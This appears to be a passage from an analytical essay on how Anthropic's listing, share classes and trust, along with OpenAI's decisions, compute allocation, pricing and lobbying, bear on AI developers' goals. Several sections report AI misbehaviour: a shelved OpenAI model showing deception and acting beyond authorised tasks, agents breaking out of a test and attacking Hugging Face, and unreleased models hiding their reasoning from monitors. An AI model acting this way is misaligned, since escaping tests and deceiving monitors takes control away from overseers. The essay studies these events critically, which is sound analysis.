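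*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains from the final prospectus that five of those seven companies already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Some of their money had already been promised. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion of shares cut the remainder to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and began using its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. Anthropic gained by getting the $12.5 billion at once, without having to meet the conditions.

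The suppliers received shares with no vote on general matters. Amazon, which owns 14.6 percent of the company, and Google, which owns 13.4 percent, have the same kind of shares. Their power over Anthropic still comes from contracts. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of stock. Zinner points out that having contractual rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

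Anthropic probably didn't need the money from a listing soon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October filing with regulators, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its commitments for the twelve months from the end of September came to $70.7 billion, so it could have paid them without a listing. No lender or supplier could have forced it to list in 2026.

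Over a longer period, however, Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. It raised money well before the payments were due, as the convergence view predicts, and gave up only about 8 percent of the company to do so. A firm devoted to profit or one that thought its mission required the biggest possible models would have done the same.

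Employees also had a financial reason to want a listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees had combined holdings of an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. Bernstein's study of earlier listings suggests that some of the best researchers will now leave.

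### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The listing also changed who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One vote a share, and at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
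| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders.

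Berle and Means worried about people who control a company but own little of it. Anthropic's founders hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, and they have pledged to give away 80 percent. If Anthropic gave up $1 billion now to make a model safer, the founders would bear about $100 million of the loss. After the donations, they would bear about $20 million and still have the same votes. The donations would weaken their financial reason to resist costly precautions and any other expensive project equally.

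Keeping control seems to have cost Anthropic's founders very little. Google's founders made a similar arrangement in 2004, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41 percent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors evidently accept such terms from companies they want to own, so the structure is poor evidence that the founders sacrificed money for the mission.

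News reports disagree about how many of the board's seven directors the trust chooses. NPR counts four, while Ortutay counts three and a further director whom the trust cannot choose alone. According to the prospectus, the trust's directors are a majority of the board, so four is the right count. But the trust can only nominate one of those four, and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to appoint or remove that director. The trust and the founders can therefore each fill three seats alone, but neither can fill the remaining seat without the other.

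Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee. Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from that rule. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The exemption has thus helped the founders limit the trust's power.

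The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, but in early October, before the listing, it did not have a working majority. One of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can influence the release of a dangerous model only by advising the company or by choosing and replacing directors, which takes time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing such a model.

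In November the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with the fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they are a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, they may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Dissolving the trust

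The founders and shareholders, acting together, can also dissolve the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) thought Anthropic's structure was a better model than OpenAI's, and Fortune describes the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference between the two structures. NPR reports that the new terms require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore save the trust, whatever investors want, but its survival now depends on people it may one day need to overrule.

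Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR how that might happen. If the trust's side wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, he said, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in a similar way in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could make the same threat, and would also have a legal route.

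Tallarita also expects the share price to put pressure on the company. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell. If a delayed release caused a 10 percent fall in the price, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Such a loss can now happen in an afternoon, whereas before the listing, a private investor's disappointment would have taken months to reach employees through a lower valuation.

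Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also doubted the trust's power. He told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might be unable to remove a majority. He was more hopeful about disclosure. A listed company must publish its finances and answer investors' questions, which he thought could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's charter. But disclosure works only if somebody can act on it, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders on a general resolution.

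On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei responded to the doubts. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that more money made it easier to do the right thing. He has a point, because a company with $117 billion in new cash can afford to delay a product. But it can also afford to build faster, since a large reserve is useful for almost any goal.

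Anthropic's filing is more guarded than the speech. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not do the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" unless the whole industry does. He adds that the core of the business plan is to use AI to develop better AI faster, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the filing is probably the better guide to what the company will do alone.

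### OpenAI postpones its own listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June, shortly after Anthropic did, and said that some things are easier as a private company. In September Altman said that the company had delayed its plans for safety reasons. At a conference in November he described the rivalry between the leading developers as "a race dynamic in the fog of war" and called for more caution.

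Postponing its listing looks expensive for OpenAI, given that Anthropic expected to keep $117 billion after fees from its own. The delay probably also disappointed employees and investors who hoped to sell shares. They had no formal way to force a listing, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, but OpenAI's history suggests that staff and suppliers can have a lot of influence without formal power.

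Safety is a plausible motive for OpenAI's decision to wait, because a company that expects to delay models may not want to explain each delay to the stock market. Weak investor demand for its shares is another possible motive, since a company that can't get a good price loses little by waiting. But the reports of weaker demand came later, so weak demand could have influenced the decision only if OpenAI or its bankers had already seen demand falling.

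OpenAI's structure may have been another obstacle to listing. One critic of the structure told Fortune in June that if it made listing at a reasonable valuation difficult, OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general to ask for changes to the 2025 agreement. The safety explanation for the delay would become much stronger if demand recovered and OpenAI still declined to list because its models were not safe enough. Using the delay to reduce the Foundation's powers would instead support the financial explanation.

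### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

For several years Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment. The trust gained its right to elect four directors in the same month, but it had no power over strategy and no obvious way to prevent the change.

The promise had restricted Anthropic little while dangerous abilities were distant, and it would have restricted the company much more as they came closer. The timing therefore seems to count against the leadership view, at least if the founders' convictions were meant to settle such questions. Still, dropping a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly, and Anthropic's mission can be used to argue for dropping this one. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, the most capable models would come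 from companies that it considers less careful.

How far competition forced the decision depends on what Anthropic stood to lose. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company's eventual lead to be less than a month, so a pause of even a few weeks could let a rival overtake it. But a pause would not have put Anthropic out of business, given its reserves later in the year, so the company was protecting its rank, whereas the selection argument concerns survival.

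Anthropic's founders would reply that staying among the leaders is part of the mission, because only a leading company can influence how others build AI. CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But this reasoning justifies almost any step that keeps the company ahead. Once competition is treated as part of the mission rather than a constraint on it, an outsider can no longer tell whether a company puts safety or winning first.

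On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

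The accusation of racing matches Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan, so Anthropic and its critics disagree more about whether the company's actions are justified than about what it is doing. The number of signatures adds little to the argument, because some signers want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down. They are unlikely to have had the same company in mind as a safe alternative.

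*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the wider loss of allies who had helped make the company what it was. That loss could hurt recruiting, because people who worry about AI have been an important source of staff. Investors don't seem to have been very concerned, and they pushed the shares to $88.91 by the end of the second day.

### A refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is harder to explain by financial motives. The company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

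Anthropic fought the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

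The government tried to force Anthropic to make the opposite choice. It had real power over the company, because a government can withhold the contracts, permits and goodwill that an AI developer needs. Anthropic could have ended the dispute by accepting the government's terms, but it kept refusing even after the penalty became real. Google, facing the same government, agreed to almost any use of its models.

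The contrast between Google and Anthropic counts against a simple structural view, but not conclusively, because the two companies differed in structure as well as in leadership. Google is an ordinary listed company, while Anthropic was still private, with its founders and a trust in charge. Google also sells many other things to the government. It would be better to compare Anthropic with another public benefit corporation that had similar investors and was offered the same contract.

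Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, suggests a less flattering motive: Anthropic feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the government, because it believes in its own commitment to safety. The refusal would then be partly an attempt to decide how a state may use a powerful technology, which is a form of influence. The convergence view would also explain the dispute, but awkwardly, since a company that mainly wanted influence over the government would not usually choose to oppose it in court.

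The refusal may also have earned back what it cost, since it could have reassured customers, foreign buyers and the company's own staff. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, so the designation did not stop the company from growing. Growth had slowed, but he blames weaker models, competition and possibly the season. Even so, the founders couldn't have known how investors would react, and they accepted a large risk for a restriction that nobody had forced on them. Of the year's decisions, this is the best evidence that a company's leaders can resist financial and government pressure at the same time.

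### OpenAI holds back a model

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

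OpenAI gave up the expected sales of its next flagship when Anthropic was ahead or close. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the gap in its plans lasted seven weeks at most. That loss matters to a company in a close race, but it is small compared with abandoning a line of research.

Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Customers and investors had no formal way to make OpenAI release GPT-6.1.

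The same month, the Foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had argued with Critch about runaway automated companies. He attends the commercial company's board meetings as an observer, without a vote. He and Zico Kolter are the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, the number OpenAI had promised a year earlier. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for the directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

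But a company could also shelve a model like GPT-6.1 to protect its profits. Customers who give an AI agent access to their accounts and computers don't want it to deceive them or do things they haven't authorised. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. In July its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued it over the attack. Releasing a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests would have been hard to defend in court.

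Both safety and long-term profit favored this decision, and only short-term sales weighed against it. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's effective goal is not next quarter's revenue, but it doesn't show what the company would do with a model that was popular with customers and worried only its safety staff.

### Calls for common limits

By autumn the leaders of both companies were asking for limits on the whole industry. In his September essay, *We must pace the frontier*, Amodei wrote that not building advanced AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless".

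On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

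A company can want such limits because competition makes it hard to hold back alone. In the following example, two developers face the same choice, and each number is the value one of them places on an outcome, counting both profit and danger.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 8 | 2 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 4 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 rather than 8 if the rival slows down, and 4 rather than 2 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, even though each would get 8 if both slowed down. An enforceable agreement to slow down solves the problem, but a promise by one company does not, because the other still gains by racing. By this reasoning, a developer could sincerely drop a unilateral commitment in February and ask for a common one in September.

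A company that doesn't care about danger might also ask for limits. If a rule would delay it by two months and its main rival by five, it would gain three months on the rival. To tell whether a company is concerned about danger or seeking an advantage, one would look at whether it supports a rule that hurts it more than its competitors, and whether it keeps supporting limits after its competitive position changes.

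The timing in 2026 offers a little evidence for the second motive. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter, when Amodei published his essay, as a period when Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. Altman and Brockman made their proposal less than two weeks after Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's newest model second to Anthropic's. Each company asked for restraint when the other was arguably ahead. But the year's safety failures had alarmed both companies, and they might have made the same proposals if they had been ahead.

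The choice of measure could give one company an advantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average (a geometric mean over many words), its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers' scores are comparable if they all use the same text and units.

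Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Such training can make a model much better at those tasks without improving how well it predicts text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

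Kaplan's objection is sound, but it would also suit a company that expected to do badly under the rule. Anthropic's decision to publish the figures is more informative about its motives than either side's argument, because it gave competitors information the company could have kept to itself. A developer that only wanted to delay an agreement could have criticised the measure without disclosing anything.

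Companies can also use legislation to pursue both safety and their own advantage. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not convinced that the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single national rule might make safety requirements easier to enforce, but it would also spare Anthropic from having to comply with stricter state laws.

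However, a cap on the most advanced models would allow developers a few months behind to catch up, and the leaders would lose the position that lets them charge high prices and attract the best staff. That gives both companies a reason to insist that the limits cover everyone, including Chinese developers, whether they are worried about safety or about being undercut on price.

In CA23's account, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to make AI safer. This plan combines the two motives, because a company that needs a lead before it can be cautious has a reason to slow its rivals even if it is entirely sincere about safety. A limit that applied to every developer would let the company be cautious without first getting ahead.

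## Selling, using or withholding a more capable AI

While the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing common limits in late 2026, both companies already had models much more capable than the ones they sold. A developer in that position has five main options, which it can combine.

| Option | What the developer gains | What it risks or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Revenue, and customers who come to rely on it | Misuse, and rivals who can study the model |
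| Use it for AI research | Better models sooner | Compute that customers would have paid for |
| Enter other industries with it | Profits that its customers would have made | The trust of those customers |
| Use it to gain political influence | Friendlier laws and more contracts | Public suspicion |
| Hold it back | Time for tests | Sales, and perhaps its lead |

Whether a developer sells, uses or withholds a more capable AI depends on the developer's goal, who owns the other things the developer needs, how much money the developer has to bring in and how scarce compute is.

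### When inventors sell and when they go it alone

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the profits of an invention to others. One of his cases was EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CAT scanner to the American market in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training, support and quick repairs, which General Electric was much better placed to provide. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

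Teece's advice to a firm with an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who controls the "complementary assets", such as the factories, sales staff and repair service that turn it into a product people will buy. If copying is hard, the firm can license the invention and take its time. If copying is easy and the complementary assets are scarce and specialised, their owners will collect most of the profit. The firm should then acquire those assets if it has the cash and its competitors are not too far ahead, and otherwise find a partner.

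If a new AI model designs promising drugs, its developer would need to run clinical trials, win regulators' approval and build a sales force. Drug companies are already set up to do this, so Teece would probably recommend selling them access to the model or forming a partnership. If the model writes accounting software instead, the developer already has most of what it needs. It could sell the software itself, competing with customers who had been using its models to write theirs. A still better model might supply some of the missing assets, such as customer support, and make more industries worth entering. Teece assumes throughout that the inventor wants profit, so the developer could make any of these moves without changing its goal.

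For AI developers, the scarcest complementary asset is compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, as Teece would advise a firm with plenty of cash to do. By contrast, SpaceX, which also develops AI models, rents some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to the research group Epoch AI. That counts somewhat against the convergence view, since a company seeking every advantage for its own models would be unlikely to supply its rivals. However, SpaceX may be using the rent to pay for more compute later.

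### Dividing compute between customers and research

An example helps separate the effect of finance from the effect of goals. A firm has 100 units of compute. It sells *s* units to customers for 20√*s* and uses *r* units for research, which is worth *V*√*r* to the firm. The square roots make each further unit add less than the one before. *V* is how much the firm values better models, whether because it expects to sell them later or because its founders want to cure diseases with them.

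The firm does best when the last unit of compute adds as much in research as it does with customers, which happens when *r*/*s* = (*V*/20)². Research gets a quarter as much compute as customers if *V* = 10, and four times as much if *V* = 40. If lenders require revenue of at least 150, the firm must give customers at least (150/20)², or about 56 units, however much it values research.

| Value of *V* | Revenue the lenders require | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Revenue |
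|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 80 | 20 | 179 |
| 40 | None | 20 | 80 | 89 |
| 40 | 150 | 56 | 44 | 150 |

The firms in the last two rows have the same goal, but the lenders' requirement nearly halves the share of compute that goes to research. As with Baumol's sales maximiser, the constraint also makes the goal hard for an outsider to infer, since a firm with no lenders and a *V* of about 18 would put the same 44 units into research. If both this firm and the one with lenders obtained 50 more units of compute, the one with lenders would put all 50 into research, because it already earns enough to satisfy them, while the other would put in about 22.

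A more capable model can also change the split, because it may make research more productive and so raise *V*. A firm that cares only about profit would then move compute from customers to research, though outsiders might think it was giving up business for science.

Regulators could also control the split directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a developer that devotes 66 percent of its compute to making models more capable. A limit reduces that share to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. In the simpler example above, a cap of 20 units would make the firm with *V* = 40 divide its compute as the firm with *V* = 10 does, though it would still want to do more research.

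### Pricing for profit and for other people's benefit

A developer that decides to sell must also set a price. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, worked out what an AI company should charge if it values other people's welfare as well as its own profit. They started from a standard rule for a monopolist, in which *P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 percent. They added a multiplier *M* for the firm's motives:

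(*P* − *MC*)/*P* = *M*/ε

*M* is 1 for a firm that wants only profit. Valuing cheap access for everyone lowers *M*. Concern for poor workers who compete with the AI raises it, and so does a wish to avoid sudden falls in wages.

Suppose that a unit of AI work costs $10 to supply and the elasticity of demand is 3. A firm that maximises profit charges $15. A firm that values a dollar of benefit to others as much as 50 cents of its own profit has an *M* of 0.5, so it charges $12. Compared with the first firm, it sells nearly twice as much and earns about 22 percent less profit. Its customers gain almost $4 for every dollar of profit it gives up.

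Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. For each, they imagined one company with a monopoly on an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a person. They assumed that the work as a whole has an elasticity of 3 and that 4 percent of workers leave the occupation each year. The table gives the markup over cost that each of four kinds of firm would charge.

| What the firm values | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
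|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and wide access | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, access, fairness and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

The profit maximiser's markup rises because the workers who compete with its AI gradually leave. Fairness makes surprisingly little difference. Cashiers, for instance, are among the lowest-paid workers, but their households are on average near the middle of the income distribution, so protecting their wages isn't a very good way to help the poor.

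When Lehr and Restrepo lowered the AI's assumed cost from half of a worker's to a fifth, concern for workers mattered even less. Profits and customers' benefits grow with the amount of AI sold, while the possible harm to a given group of workers does not grow in proportion. A socially minded firm would therefore give less weight to wages if its AI were very capable than if it were weaker. This result depends heavily on displaced workers finding other jobs, and it would be much less reassuring if the AI could do those jobs too.

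The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that the firm sells its AI, with no option of keeping it for research, and can buy all the compute it wants at a fixed price. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company short of chips can't widen access much by cutting its price, because more customers would then compete for the same capacity. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, though the recommendation to charge less than customers would pay doesn't obviously benefit the company.

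These results make it hard to infer a firm's goal from its prices. A firm may charge a high price out of greed or out of concern for workers. It may charge a low price out of generosity, but Lehr and Restrepo also show that competition between several suppliers brings prices close to cost, even if they all care only about profit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their compute

So far, the most visible use of better models has been to sell them. OpenAI's revenue, extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

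Anthropic spent a large share of its money on research in 2025. It expected about $4.5 billion of revenue that year, and Epoch AI puts its expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Training alone cost nearly as much as its expected revenue. Investors made up the difference, so their money had the opposite effect to the lenders' money in the example. Shareholders who expect to profit from future models may be happy to pay for research that today's customers wouldn't fund.

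By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic no longer needed investors to cover its running costs. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which means the company spent about 89 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with more than two dollars in 2025. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference between them is far too small to explain the change. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. According to R&D World, it spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, more than Merck or Eli Lilly.

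According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even if this makes it harder to serve customers. This minimum is for research, unlike the one in the example, which lenders set for customers. When chips are scarce, Anthropic's policy means turning away paying work, so it is evidence that the company puts its next model ahead of current sales. But a company that cared only about its profits in 2030 might do the same, so the policy doesn't show why Anthropic makes this choice.

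The split isn't entirely up to the developer either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the companies' models on their own clouds, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Anthropic published figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would expect them to shift if developers agreed to slow down together, which suggests that its present choices partly reflect what its rivals are doing.

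### AI that helps to build AI

A model is most valuable for research when it can do the research itself. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much this was happening at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the study found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

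Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the true share is below half. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the work researchers can do while research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If compute doubles as well, progress becomes twice as fast. A company whose researchers have become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli attributes part of the resulting speedup to the chips.

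The disagreement is partly about what to call the cause, since the company might not have bought the extra chips for research if AI had not made its researchers faster. On both accounts, *V* seems to rise as models improve. A developer whose models make its researchers more productive has more reason to move compute from customers to research and build a still better model. This cycle could continue for a long time without anyone at the company deciding to change its purpose.

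Outsiders may find it hard to follow such a shift. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. A company would want to keep that information secret whether it was worried about a dangerous race or trying to win one. New releases are also a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training of models.

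### Spending on political influence

Both companies are also spending more to influence policy. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures reported by the Norwegian technology site digi.no (*KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, but neither spent more than in earlier years. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

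The increase continued in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the news division of the watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

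Election spending was much larger. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and some to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total combines gifts from companies with gifts from individuals such as Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, so readers can't use it to tell what the firms wanted from what their leaders wanted.

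Influence is far cheaper than compute. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure every 47 minutes as it spent on lobbying in half a year. The small lobbying budget doesn't mean that influence is a low priority, since a company can't usefully hire a thousand times as many lobbyists. The growth in lobbying spending is more informative. It fits the convergence view, but Congress was also considering dozens of AI bills, and even a company with no wider ambitions would lobby over laws that could raise its costs. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Any rich company could have spent this money without owning a better model, so these figures are weak evidence of how a developer would use the model itself in politics.

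### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate over the remaining option. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. Researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally and not sell them. Others wanted to stop training new models.

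Stopping training and deploying a model only internally would both keep a dangerous model away from customers, but a company that stops training gives up research as well as sales. With internal deployment, it gives up some sales but can still use the model for research, which may be its most valuable use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The company might also use such a model to design its successor, which could widen its lead.

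Withholding the model wouldn't make it safe, either. Mills attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Axios, saying that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Those delays are better evidence of caution than a postponed launch, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, because they slowed the company's own research as well as its sales.

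Finance affects who can afford to withhold a model. If the firm with *V* = 40 sells only an older model, its sales earn 16√*s* instead of 20√*s*.

| Lenders' requirement | Model sold | Compute for customers | Compute for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best | 20 | 80 |
| None | Older | 14 | 86 |
| 150 | Best | 56 | 44 |
| 150 | Older | 88 | 12 |

The firm loses about a third of its revenue and does slightly more research if it has no lenders, but if it has them, it needs far more compute to earn the same 150 from a worse product, and its research nearly stops. A company that still depends on customers' money will therefore have trouble withholding its best model, even if its safety staff advise it. Anthropic, with its large reserves, could withhold one more easily.

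Several employees told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters, so the report doesn't show how common the fear was. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If either company does withhold a model from release, the best evidence of its motive will be how it uses the model afterwards. A company acting out of caution should also limit what its own researchers do with the model and release it once it is safe, whereas a company that wanted a lead would do neither.

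### Models with instructions to maximise profit

A company that uses capable models internally also has to give them a goal. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So of MIT tested what happens when that goal is profit. He had eight AI models from different developers act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document and reported on it to the finance chief and the board. Every document described a possible safety problem and included a company expert's reassuring explanation.

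- Accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the company's threshold of five for alerting the board.
- Near-accidents were far more common on one shift, which a manager put down to that shift's good habits of reporting them.
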